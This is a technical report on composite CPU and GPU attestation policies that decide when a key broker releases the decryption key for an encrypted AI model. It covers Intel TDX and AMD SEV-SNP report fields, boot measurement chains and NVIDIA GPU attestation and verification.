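# Composite CPU and GPU Attestation Policies for Protected AI Models

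## What these policies are for and how attestation works

A composite attestation policy is a set of rules for deciding whether a computer may receive the key that decrypts an AI model. In attestation, a chip produces a digitally signed report of what hardware it is and what software the machine has loaded. The policy is composite because large models run on both a general-purpose processor (CPU) and a graphics processor (GPU), and both must produce acceptable evidence before the key is released.

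Such rules matter when a company wants its model to run on a machine that somebody else owns. Without them, the company has two options. It can keep the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) on its own servers and sell access over the internet, but then customers have to send out their data. Or it can give customers the weights, with no way to get them back. NVIDIA, the chip maker, presents confidential computing as a third option that protects both the model and the data. Confidential computing uses hardware that prevents the machine's own administrator from accessing software while it runs and lets outsiders check this.

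Attestation identifies hardware and software, but it does not show that a model behaves well. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers trusted hardware, describes the assurance as a certificate that a particular output came from running a particular program on a particular input. A model that gives dangerous medical advice, or one that somebody tampered with during training, passes the same check as a sound model if the right person approved the file.

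### Three parties with reasons for distrust

The running example in this report is a provider that ships an encrypted model with 70 billion parameters to a customer's server. The weights take up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, and the model runs in one virtual machine with one GPU.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from a security company and the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes three parties to such an arrangement: the model provider, the data owner, and the operator of the server. The provider fears theft, because an administrator with full control of an ordinary server can read anything in its memory and needs to copy the 140 GB only once. The data owner fears that the operator or the provider will see its prompts and the model's answers. The operator worries about having to run somebody else's software. NVIDIA's *Building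 a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists the risks, including malicious code and attempts to break out into the host (the physical server with its operating system and the software that manages virtual machines).

In the example, the customer is both data owner and operator. Even so, the staff who may read a company's confidential records and the staff who administer its servers are often different people, and from the provider's perspective either group might steal the weights.

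Confidential computing reduces each party's power compared with an ordinary machine, but not equally. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator launches and runs the virtual machine but never holds the model key or sees decrypted memory. The design does not prevent the operator from cutting the power or refusing to start the machine. The provider supplies the contents of the virtual machine and sets the conditions for releasing the key, but does not gain access to the customer's stored data or operational logs.

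The data owner is in the weakest position because the provider wrote the software that will read the owner's prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that every party must be able to audit the source code and have assurance that the running program was built from it. NVIDIA considers signed files, agreed network paths and logging rules usually sufficient, with source review for high-assurance cases. Yet NVIDIA also lists a malicious virtual machine image from the provider among the dangers its design does not cover. The stricter view seems right for data owners. If they cannot inspect the software, attestation confirms only that the provider's chosen software is running, not that it can be trusted with their prompts.

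### What a signed measurement proves

Attestation combines a few ordinary cryptographic tools. The first is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a hash. A measurement is the hash of a piece of software or a configuration, which the machine computes and records while loading it.

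A measurement alone proves very little, because the approved software is often public and a thief could compute its hash on a laptop and submit it. With a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from the holder of the private key and has not changed since. A chip built for attestation holds a private key that its software cannot extract. The chip uses this key to sign the measurements, and the signed package is called evidence.

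But the thief can generate a pair of keys too, so the checker needs to know which public keys belong to real chips. The manufacturer provides this information by issuing certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The manufacturer's root key typically signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs one for the key in the chip. The checker follows this chain up to a root certificate that it already has from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. If any link fails verification, the checker can't trust the evidence, even if the measurements look correct.

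Someone could still alter the machine and then replay a genuine report recorded before the change. To prevent this, the checker sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and accepts only evidence that contains it.

### Why the CPU's word is not enough

Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks. But while a program runs, its data sit unencrypted in memory, where the host's software can read them, as the *Confidential Computing Primer* explains to customers of the AI company Cohere. Homomorphic encryption could in principle avoid this by computing on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for AI inference (running a trained model) at the scale and speed required. The weights therefore have to exist unencrypted somewhere, and the practical problem is to make that place small and well guarded.

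On the CPU side, the protected environment is a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others under the control of a program called the hypervisor, which can ordinarily read all of them. In a confidential virtual machine, called the guest from here on, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that no software can reach and blocks access from the host. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Older designs such as Intel's SGX offered little memory and required specially written programs, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. The newer guests run general software much as any virtual machine would.

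The guest decrypts the 140 GB of weights and sends them over the server's internal connections to the GPU, which does the heavy arithmetic. The weights stay there for as long as the model is in service, along with the prompts and intermediate results of every request. If the GPU is in its ordinary mode, the CPU's protection does not cover any of this data, and the operator could reach the weights through the GPU. The CPU's report would still accurately show a genuine processor, an approved guest and correct measurements, so a policy that checked only the CPU would release the key.

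A confidential GPU closes this route. In confidential mode, it isolates its memory from the host, protects its traffic with the guest, and signs a report of its own state. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), an account of a private chat system from a Stanford laboratory, says NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to offer such a mode. It also says that checking only the GPU is also insufficient, because the CPU process that launches the GPU's work handles the plaintext, the tokenization, and the weights.

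Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the accelerator alone would suffice, because the decryption key would exist only inside it and the CPU would pass along ciphertext it could not read. The running example follows their other design, which has two protected environments and an encrypted channel between them. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* gives a usable rule for this arrangement: any component that can reach plaintext weights, prompts, responses or intermediate values must lie inside the boundary that attestation covers. The policy's author must apply that rule to both chips and make sure that the two reports describe parts of the same running system.

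### Who checks, and who decides

The usual vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force's Remote Attestation Procedures architecture. The attester is the system that produces evidence about itself, here the guest together with its GPU. The verifier checks the signatures and certificate chains and compares the measurements with known-good values approved in advance. It then issues a signed verdict, called the attestation result, and the relying party acts on it.

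In a scheme for protecting weights, the most important relying party is the key broker, the service that releases a decryption key when the attestation result satisfies the release rule. Software often separates checking evidence from releasing keys. Trustee, an open-source package that NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes, has one service that communicates with guests and releases secrets, a second that verifies evidence, and a third that stores the known-good values. By default, Trustee rejects any request without valid hardware evidence.

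The verifier can confirm that a measurement equals an approved value, but people decide which values to approve and write the rule for releasing the key. Anyone who can change either the approved values or the rule can obtain the key without breaking any cryptography, which is why NVIDIA counts a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not address.

Attestation can have more than one relying party. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* argues that private inference with a proprietary model needs attestation in both directions, with the provider checking the machine before releasing the key and the user checking it before sending a prompt. The evidence may be largely the same, but the provider wants to know that the weights cannot get out, while the user wants to know this about the prompt.

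### From encrypted file to released key

In the example, the provider encrypts the 140 GB of weights and delivers them to the customer, who may store them on any disk because they are useless without the key. The customer then starts the guest, which contains a program for loading and running models but none of the provider's secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who took the guest image apart could find a secret stored there, so the key has to arrive later. The guest collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU and sends it for verification with a newly generated public key. If the verifier accepts the evidence and the result satisfies the release rule, the key broker encrypts the model key, typically 32 bytes long, so that only this guest can decrypt it. The guest then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted channel. The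 policy thus controls access to the weights by determining whether the broker releases the key. The full exchange has more steps, which are described with the release rules.

### Uses as of 2026

Some companies already use this technology to place weights on other people's machines. According to NVIDIA, Dell and SpaceXAI protect proprietary weights and company data on servers at the customer's site, and Deepgram and Fortanix do the same for speech models in regulated industries. NVIDIA offers three forms of deployment: confidential virtual machines, as in the running example; confidential containers, which wrap each unit of a Kubernetes cluster in a small virtual machine; and, since October 21, 2026, "confidential bare metal". Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported that this last option lets developers of frontier models run sensitive work on third parties' dedicated servers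 while managing the software themselves.

Protecting model weights is a matter of security as well as revenue. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, told the Confidential Computing Summit in June that AI able to find software flaws could give defenders a permanent advantage, and that a leak of the model's weights would reverse it overnight. He called confidential computing "the control that protects the control." The case for protecting weights does not depend on his forecast. RAND's report on securing model weights defines five levels of protection and strongly recommends confidential computing for the top two, which are meant to withstand state-backed thieves.

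The running example does not reach those levels. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of RAND's conditions, the hardware must protect against physical attack, the encryption key must originate and remain inside the protected environment, and the code must be fixed in advance, audited and signed. The example can meet the code condition, but its key comes from a broker outside the guest, and NVIDIA excludes physical attack from the threats its confidential virtual machine design covers.

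The other main use is private inference, where the aim is to protect the user's data. In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for its devices, to Google's data centres. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, describe the hardware as Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple did not want to rely on the Intel and NVIDIA hardware alone. According to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple requires attestation to use at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that an attacker could use to extract user data. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the machines in the fleet.

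Cohere launched an encrypted version of its Model Vault service in September 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes it as a way to keep customers' data from Cohere itself. The customer's software checks an attestation result from Intel's verification service and refuses to connect if the environment is not genuine or runs unexpected code. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that an observer can still see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they call. It also acknowledges that some of the vendors' firmware is closed, so attestation can confirm its version but outsiders cannot inspect it.

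Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which accompanied the 2025 paper with Pattern Labs, describes a different design, partly because not all accelerators fully support confidential computing. Most of the inference server therefore stays untrusted. Only a small loader in a separate virtual machine handles decrypted data, and it accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's secure build system. A key server releases the decryption keys once the loader has proved its identity. Anthropic described this as early research. Because sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator was not yet well established, it would rely for the time being on its compute providers for the physical security of the data centre and for the hypervisor. It added that a hardware root of trust attached to the accelerator would considerably reduce what it had to trust.

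## What the CPU can prove about the guest software

Intel and AMD processors describe the guest's software and settings in signed reports with fixed fields. The host chooses the values of several fields when it starts the guest, so a policy that doesn't check one of these fields accepts whatever value the host chose.

On AMD's chip, a separate security processor assembles and signs the report. Intel splits this work into two steps. The TDX module, a layer of Intel software between the hypervisor and the guest, assembles a local report that only the same CPU can authenticate. A quoting enclave, a small protected program on the server, then checks the local report and signs a version that outsiders can verify, called a quote. Intel (2025) warns in its specification for the module that the local check can fail for harmless reasons, such as a microcode update between the two steps, and suggests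 retrying three to five times. A policy can therefore allow retries when a quote fails, but it must still require a valid quote before the key is released.

The two formats cover much the same ground under different names:

| What the field records | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Guest memory at launch | MRTD | MEASUREMENT |
| Software loaded afterwards | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | no such field |
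| Data chosen by the caller | REPORTDATA | REPORT_DATA |
| Settings fixed at launch | MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | HOST_DATA |
| Debug access | a bit in ATTRIBUTES | bit 19 of POLICY |
| Security versions | CPUSVN, TEE_TCB_SVN | current, committed, reported and launch TCB |
| Platform identity | platform instance ID | CHIP_ID |

### The launch measurement and the debug flag

When the host creates a guest, it copies the first pages of software into the guest's memory, and the processor hashes them as they arrive. On TDX, the result is a 48-byte SHA-384 digest called MRTD. One operation adds a page and hashes its address into the digest, and another hashes in the page's contents, 256 bytes at a time. A final operation finalizes the digest before the guest runs.

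AMD combines address and contents in a single record. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) gives the rule for each 4 KB page, which in outline is:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest ‖ hash of the page's contents ‖ page type ‖ access permissions ‖ address)

The sign ‖ means the processor joins the values end to end before hashing them. Because each digest is computed from the one before it, the final digest depends on every page, its place in memory and the order of loading.

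A policy should require the launch measurement to match a value on the provider's approved list. One image can have several valid values. On AMD processors, for example, the measurement also covers the initial state of each virtual processor, so the same image produces different digests with eight and sixteen virtual processors.

Neither launch measurement includes the debug setting. The customer could therefore start the approved image in debug mode and get the approved measurement, while the host could read the guest's memory. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, describes this access for TDX. AMD's firmware has a command that lets the hypervisor decrypt a debug guest's memory. Every release rule for real weights must require the debug flag to be zero.

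On AMD the debug flag is part of an 8-byte guest policy that also holds other settings. One bit permits a migration agent, a second guest that can move the first to another machine. AMD counts this agent as part of the trusted computing base and advises verifiers to check its report as well. Other bits control whether two threads may share a processor core and whether the chip must hide encrypted memory from the host. Comparing the whole field with an expected value is safer than testing the debug bit alone. On TDX the host can attach a migration service without the guest's approval, but the report includes a hash of the attached services. If the provider doesn't plan to move guests between machines, its policy should require that hash to be zero.

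### Values chosen by the guest and by the host

Both chips let the guest put 64 bytes of its choice into the report, and neither interprets them. The guest uses this field for the verifier's nonce and a hash of its public key. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes how the container product Contrast fills the field with a digest of the nonce and the guest's TLS key. The verifier has to recompute that digest from the nonce it sent and the key it received.

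Skipping this step would be a serious mistake on AMD because the host can also request a report about a running guest. The signature and measurement in such a report are genuine, but the 64 bytes are all zeros. If the policy ignored them, the operator could submit the report with its own public key and receive the model key. AMD also marks host requests with a special value in the privilege-level field. SEV-SNP divides a guest into four privilege levels, with 0 the most powerful, and software can't obtain a report for a level more powerful than its own. The policy should therefore specify the expected level.

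The host sets a few other values at launch, and nobody can change them afterwards. TDX has three 48-byte identifiers. According to Linux kernel documentation (2025), MRCONFIGID usually identifies the operating-system or run-time configuration, MROWNER the guest's owner, and MROWNERCONFIG the owner's settings for a workload. AMD has a single 32-byte field, HOST_DATA. These values prove only what the host supplied at launch, so a policy should require the exact hash it expects, or zeros if the guest does not use the field. TDX also reports XFAM, a mask of the processor features the guest can use, which the policy can compare with a fixed value.

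AMD also lets the guest's owner sign the expected launch digest and guest policy in an identity block, and the firmware stops the launch if either differs. The report then includes a hash of the owner's public key, so an attestation policy can accept all images that this owner signed without listing each digest. The attestation policy must check for that specific key hash. The Contrast software, for instance, uses a constant in place of a real signature and calculates a public key that fits it, so nobody holds the private key. An attestation policy that accepted any nonzero key hash would accept such a block from anyone.

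### Security versions and platform identity

A correct measurement is weak evidence if the firmware that produced it has a known flaw. Both manufacturers give each security-relevant component a version number, which they raise when they fix a flaw in it. For TDX, the verifier compares these numbers with Intel's published list to get a status and the identifiers of any relevant security advisories. The policy should state which statuses it accepts.

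AMD's report contains four sets of versions, and the differences matter because the host has some control over them:

- The current version describes the firmware now running. The host can install an update provisionally and go back to the older firmware later.
- The committed version sets a floor below which the host can no longer go back.
- The reported version is one the host selects, up to the installed version. The chip derives its signing key from this version and a secret of its own.
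- The launch version describes the firmware at the time the guest started or arrived from another machine.

A policy should set minimums for the last three. The reported version is the most trustworthy because AMD's certificate ties the signing key to it. An attacker who extracted a key from a chip with old firmware could write any number into the other fields, but could not produce a signature that matched a newer certificate. The launch version matters because someone may have tampered with a guest that started under flawed firmware before the update. After a live update of the TDX module, Intel's quote similarly contains both the version now running and the module's measurement and version from when the guest was created.

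The policy must compare each component's version separately. AMD packs the versions into one 64-bit number with the microcode in the highest byte. If the policy requires microcode 219 and boot loader 4, a server with microcode 220 and boot loader 3 has a packed number above the minimum even though its boot loader is too old. The position of some components also differs between processor generations, so a parser written for the chips codenamed Milan and Genoa misreads a report from Turin.

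Minimum versions copied from one site may exclude servers at another. The confidential computing company enclaive found microcode version 219 on Azure and Google Cloud when Amazon's cloud had 220. In the running example, the customer maintains the server, so the provider has to agree on minimum versions that the customer can install.

A valid signature proves that the processor is genuine but not that it belongs to a particular platform, and a thief can buy a genuine processor too. If the provider knows which server should run its model, it can require that server's identifier. Kostal and colleagues list a 16-byte value for TDX that is unique to a physical platform, and AMD's CHIP_ID serves the same purpose. The host can mask CHIP_ID, which leaves the field filled with zeros. The host can also make the chip leave the report unsigned, and the policy must reject such a report.

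AMD also offers cloud companies a signing key derived from a secret that AMD keeps for each company. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for describing AMD evidence, pairs signatures from this key with an identifier for the cloud company, and signatures from the chip's own key with CHIP_ID. For a model on one customer's premises, the policy should require the chip's own key.

### The runtime registers

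The launch measurement closes before the guest executes its first instruction. To cover what comes later, TDX has four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. They start as zeros, and software in the guest can change them only by extending them:

new register = SHA-384(old register ‖ event digest)

An event is whatever the guest's software records, such as loading a kernel, and its digest is normally the hash of what was loaded. Since version 6.16, Linux has allowed a program in the guest to extend a register by writing 48 bytes to a special file. No operation sets a register to a chosen value or resets it to zero while the guest runs.

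The guest keeps a log of events and sends it with the quote. Nobody signs the log, so the verifier replays it. For three events with digests a, b and c, it calculates:

R₁ = SHA-384(0 ‖ a)
R₂ = SHA-384(R₁ ‖ b)
R₃ = SHA-384(R₂ ‖ c)

If R₃ equals the register in the signed quote, the log contains the right digests in the right order. A toy rule in place of SHA-384 illustrates why. It multiplies the old register by 7, adds the event and keeps the last two digits. Events 12, 30 and 5 take the register from 0 to 12, then 14, then 3. If the first two events are swapped, the register goes to 30, then 22, then 59. It ends at 89 if the middle event is missing, and at 4 if the last event is 6 instead of 5.

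The toy rule is easy to cheat. Someone who has reached 59 can add an event of 90 and return to 3. Nobody knows how to find such an event with SHA-384, and the register's security depends on that.

A policy can compare the final register value with a known-good value, or it can replay the log and check each event. Replaying the log allows for harmless variation, such as a different memory size, but the policy must cover every event, including unrecognised ones. It should also check digests and ignore descriptions, because a log entry can name an approved kernel but contain the digest of another, and the replay will still succeed.

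### One boot from firmware to container agent

The registers record only what software writes to them. Their reliability therefore depends on a chain in which each program records a hash of the next before handing over control, starting with firmware that the processor itself measured. A malicious program in the chain can record the approved hash and run something else.

NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a typical stack of OVMF virtual firmware, guest kernel 6.18.5 and the Kata container runtime. Intel does not assign the registers to particular stages, so the layout depends on the guest's firmware and operating system. The table below follows the cloud platform Phala's layout for TDX and, for AMD, the common method of starting a kernel directly from the firmware.

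| Stage | TDX | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | MRTD | launch digest |
| Virtual hardware and firmware settings | RTMR0 | usually nothing |
| Kernel | RTMR1 | launch digest, through a stored hash |
| Kernel command line and initial disk | RTMR2 | launch digest, through stored hashes |
| Root file system, including the container agent | RTMR2, through a root hash on the command line | launch digest, through the same root hash |
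| Start-up settings for the agent | MRCONFIGID | HOST_DATA |

On TDX, the host loads the OVMF firmware into memory and the processor measures it into MRTD. OVMF then reads the host's description of the virtual machine. The blockchain project Secret Network lists the firmware's configuration volume, the hand-off data and the hardware tables among the contents of RTMR0. The firmware hashes the kernel into RTMR1 before starting it. The command line and the initial disk, a small temporary file system with the tools the kernel needs to find its permanent one, are measured into RTMR2.

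AMD has no runtime registers, so the launch digest has to cover the whole chain. The host places the hashes of the kernel, initial disk and command line in a page that it loads with the firmware, and the processor measures that page. When the host later delivers the files, OVMF hashes them and stops the boot if the hashes don't match. A TDX guest would instead boot an unapproved kernel and leave a record for the verifier to reject.

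The processor itself hashes only the pages that the host loads before the guest starts. The launch digest covers more than these pages only if the image's builder links further layers to them by hashes. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for confidential clusters, describes the launch measurement as covering firmware, kernel, initial file system and user space. That is true of a guest whose builder has linked all these layers in this way.

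The root file system is usually too large to hash in full at each boot, so the builder protects it with a hash tree. A 1 GiB disk, for example, has 262,144 blocks of 4 KiB. The builder hashes each block with SHA-256 and packs the 32-byte hashes into new blocks, 128 to a block, which gives 2,048 blocks. Hashing those gives 16 blocks, and hashing the 16 gives one block, whose hash is the root. The kernel reads the root hash from the command line. When a program reads a disk block, the kernel checks the block against the hashes above it, up to the root, and returns an error if any does not match. The kernel can keep verified hashes in memory to avoid checking them again.

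The 32-byte root hash on the command line fixes every bit of the disk, including the container agent, the program that fetches and starts containers. The disk must be read-only, and temporary files go to encrypted memory or a separate encrypted disk. A command line without the root hash would break the chain, which is one reason the policy has to check RTMR2.

Some settings vary between customers, such as the address of the key broker or the list of actions the agent allows. The Confidential Containers project collects them in a document called initdata, which the host passes to the guest, so that each customer does not need a separate disk image. The host also puts the document's hash in MRCONFIGID or HOST_DATA at launch. Contrast similarly uses HOST_DATA, the AMD field, to hold the hash of the rules that limit what its agent may do.

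Software on the measured disk must hash the document it received and compare the result with the launch field. Otherwise, the host could register the hash of the approved document and deliver a different one. The release rule must also require the approved hash in that field, because the host could otherwise change both the document and its registered hash.

### Virtual TPM registers on Azure

Azure instead uses a virtual trusted platform module (TPM) to measure the later stages of boot. A TPM is a security chip, common in ordinary computers, with its own measurement registers, and a virtual TPM provides the same functions in software. Intel modelled the RTMRs on TPM registers, and both use the same kind of extend formula. On Azure's confidential guests, the virtual TPM runs in a privileged layer of the guest, and the CPU measures that layer at launch. The firmware and operating system then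 extend the virtual TPM's registers as they would on a physical machine, and the virtual TPM signs the values with its own key. According to enclaive, this arrangement also requires AMD reports on Azure to come from privilege level 0, while guests on other clouds can use level 1.

The verifier now has two signed statements and must check that they come from the same guest. Otherwise the operator could combine a CPU report from a sound guest with TPM measurements from elsewhere. *CCxTrust* (Shang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that joins AMD reports with TPM evidence, and includes this kind of splicing among the attacks it defends against. The two statements can be linked by putting a hash of the TPM's public signing key in the 64 caller-chosen bytes of the CPU report. If that report was generated at the start of boot, the verifier's nonce has to go into the TPM's signed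 statement instead.

The draft by Kostal and colleagues lists what an Azure attestation result may contain about the guest, including whether secure boot was on, whether kernel debugging was enabled, and whether the system accepts test-signed programs. A policy should require secure boot and reject the other two. These conditions are weaker than a comparison of hashes because secure boot accepts any kernel signed with a trusted key, which may include kernels the provider has never examined. The draft's guest claims include the numbers of the TPM registers that the service validated, but not their values. To approve one exact kernel, a provider would have to get the values from the raw evidence, which the draft makes optional, or rely on a verifier to compare them.

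The virtual TPM also adds software to the trusted computing base, because whoever controls it can sign false measurements. On Azure, Microsoft supplies that software. The customer's own server in the running example does not need a virtual TPM on TDX, or on AMD if the launch digest covers the kernel and the root hash.

### What often stays unmeasured

The clearest documented gap is in AMD's table of processor features. Software uses the CPUID instruction to find out what the processor supports, and in a confidential guest the host supplies the answers as a table in a special page. The launch digest covers the page's type and address but not its contents. AMD's firmware checks the table and rejects answers that would make the guest insecure, but it checks only the standard and extended ranges of CPUID functions. Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* adds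 that this protection helps only if the kernel uses the checked table at every stage of boot. Otherwise, attestation gives no assurance that the host never gave the kernel false values. The policy cannot correct a kernel that fails to do this, so the provider has to choose one that handles the table correctly.

Both designs also let the host load pages without measuring their contents, though the measurement still includes the pages' addresses. Intel intends this for memory that the guest's own code will wipe and initialise, and AMD has an explicit page type for it. This creates a risk if firmware reads such a page before clearing it.

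An attacker may also be able to use firmware settings. OVMF can keep variables, such as the boot order, in a store that survives restarts. *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*, a guide to running guests with earlier versions of AMD's technology, warns that the launch measurement does not cover this store and tells users to build firmware without one. The same precaution makes sense for SEV-SNP.

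The host also supplies ACPI tables, a standard format for describing the virtual machine's devices. These tables can contain small programs, which the guest's kernel interprets with full kernel privileges. On TDX, measured firmware records the tables in RTMR0. Their hash changes with the machine's memory and devices, but a policy that ignores RTMR0 for that reason would let the host supply arbitrary tables. An AMD guest without a virtual TPM has no register for the tables, so its firmware or kernel must restrict what it accepts.

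The kernel command line also needs checking, because a single added option can make Linux start a root shell instead of the approved first program without changing the kernel's hash. Some launch tools leave out the stored hashes unless the user asks for them, in which case the AMD launch digest covers only the firmware. The provider can test for this by changing one character of the command line and seeing whether the measurement changes.

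After boot, the host's management software sends the agent instructions about which containers to start and which arguments, environment variables and disks to give them. The launch measurement doesn't include these instructions. An environment variable can make an approved program load an unapproved library, so the agent needs rules that cover arguments and variables as well as image names, and the chain described above must cover those rules. NVIDIA's profile includes such an agent policy and prohibits remote login, commands run from outside and root shells. Asad and colleagues use measured rules inside the guest to reject unapproved container images, whatever the cluster's management software requests.

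## What the GPU can prove about itself

The CPU's report covers the guest but not the GPU. In the running example, the customer's administrators can reflash the GPU's firmware, change its settings, or move it to another virtual machine. The guest should therefore not send weights to the GPU until a verifier has accepted a signed report of the GPU's state.

NVIDIA documents this process only in part. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Gu, Stephen and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the rest for the H100 from patents, talks, forum posts and the open-source parts of the driver.

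### From fused key to signed report

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives in outline like this:

attestation key = derive(fused secret, firmware measurements)

Different firmware therefore produces a different attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the verifier checks that the firmware identifier in this certificate matches the one in the report.

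The GPU contains several small processors, which start in a fixed order. The Foundation Security Processor starts first. Its boot code, which nobody can change after manufacture, checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip checks it too. The GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU on the driver's behalf, starts next, followed by SEC2, which verifies commands and wipes memory.

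The driver in the guest supplies the System Processor's firmware, placing two files in ordinary memory that the host can alter. The Foundation Security Processor verifies the signature on the first file, and the code in that file verifies the second before running it. An altered file fails the check, but an old file with a known flaw passes if NVIDIA once signed it. Finding out which version loaded requires the report.

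The driver and the System Processor then set up an encrypted session using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices. A Diffie-Hellman exchange gives both sides a shared secret that the host cannot compute from the messages it sees. On the H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from this secret: six for the System Processor, six for SEC2 and 32 for the eight copy engines that move bulk data. Each copy engine has four keys because it uses separate keys for each direction and for user and kernel programs.

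The GPU cannot read the guest's encrypted memory directly, so the sender encrypts the data and leaves it in a shared buffer for the receiver to copy out and decrypt. The host can read the buffer but finds only ciphertext. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain how the encryption also blocks replays. Both ends keep a message counter that feeds into the encryption. If the host resends message 7 when the GPU expects message 8, the authentication tag does not match and decryption fails.

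To attest the GPU, the verifier supplies a nonce, which the driver passes to the GPU. The GPU returns a report with 64 records, each holding the hash of a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also includes a block that identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 as the processor that produces the report, while an NVIDIA presentation names the Foundation Security Processor. The policy doesn't depend on which processor produces it, since the design trusts both.

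### How a verifier judges the report

The verifier starts with a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the two for its attestation and identity keys, and the driver supplies the other three, up to NVIDIA's root. Because a compromised driver could supply a false root, the verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy. It then uses OCSP, a standard protocol for checking whether a certificate has been revoked, to ask NVIDIA's revocation service about the certificates in the chain. Each query contains its own nonce, so nobody can replay an old "good" answer after a revocation.

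If the chain is valid, the verifier checks the report's signature and nonce. It then downloads two reference integrity manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. Each is a signed file in which NVIDIA publishes the known-good values for one version. The verifier checks each manifest's format, certificate chain, signature and version before using its values.

The verifier compares the GPU's records with the manifests one by one, and a single mismatch fails the GPU. Suppose the VBIOS manifest lists two acceptable hashes for record 5, and the driver manifest lists one for record 20. The GPU passes if record 5 matches either of its hashes and record 20 matches its hash. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verifier also checks that the two manifests do not both have an active value for the same record.

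The name "driver manifest" is confusing, and a developer asked about it on NVIDIA's forum in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The driver runs in the guest's encrypted memory, which the GPU cannot read. The manifest's values most likely describe the firmware that the driver delivers to the GPU, since NVIDIA ships the two together. A policy author should therefore not rely on the GPU report to detect a modified driver, and the guest's own measurements have to cover it, for example through the root hash of the guest's disk.

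NVIDIA's tools return the outcome as signed tokens, which NVIDIA describes as one for the overall result and one for each device. The overall token contains a digest of the device claims. The key broker should verify the signatures with NVIDIA's published keys and recompute the digest. Otherwise, someone could pair a good overall token with claims from another check. The broker must also compare the nonce in the token with the one it issued, because the "nonce match" claim means only that the report contains the nonce given to the GPU. If the guest chose that nonce, the claim would also be true of an old report.

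### Remote and local verification

NVIDIA offers three places to run these checks. Its Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) runs them entirely in NVIDIA's cloud. A local verifier runs on the same machine as the GPU, where it collects the evidence and compares the values. Trust Outpost, which requires an agreement with NVIDIA, runs at the customer's site.

| | NRAS | Local verifier | Trust Outpost |
|---|---|---|---|
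| Place of comparison | NVIDIA's cloud | machine with the GPU | customer's site |
| Source of manifests and revocation data | NVIDIA's services | NVIDIA's services | local cache |
| NVIDIA's rating for network dependency | high | medium | low |
| NVIDIA's rating for operational complexity | lowest | moderate | highest |

NVIDIA's *Integration Options* rates the security of NRAS as "highest" and that of the other two options as "high". That ranking is reasonable if the alternative is a verifier on the machine being checked. A broker that accepts a local result has to trust the software that produced it, so the CPU evidence must first show that the guest is running the approved verifier. NRAS avoids this because it runs elsewhere, in what NVIDIA describes as an attested enclave. But NRAS is also one more system that could wrongly approve a GPU. All three options already depend on NVIDIA for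 the chip, its certificates and its manifests.

The checks don't require a secret, so a provider that doesn't want to rely on NRAS can run them on its own server. This seems best for the running example because the guest must contact the provider's key broker anyway and can send the GPU's raw report over the same connection. The provider's verifier then fetches the manifests and revocation data, so the customer's server doesn't need a route to NVIDIA.

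Relying on NRAS also reduces availability. Intel's attestation service checks the CPU evidence itself but forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS, so a combined result needs both companies' services to be working. Trustee, the open-source package for verification and key release, also uses NRAS by default, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* says that its attestation services will eventually require an API key for production use, so an expired account could stop a model from starting.

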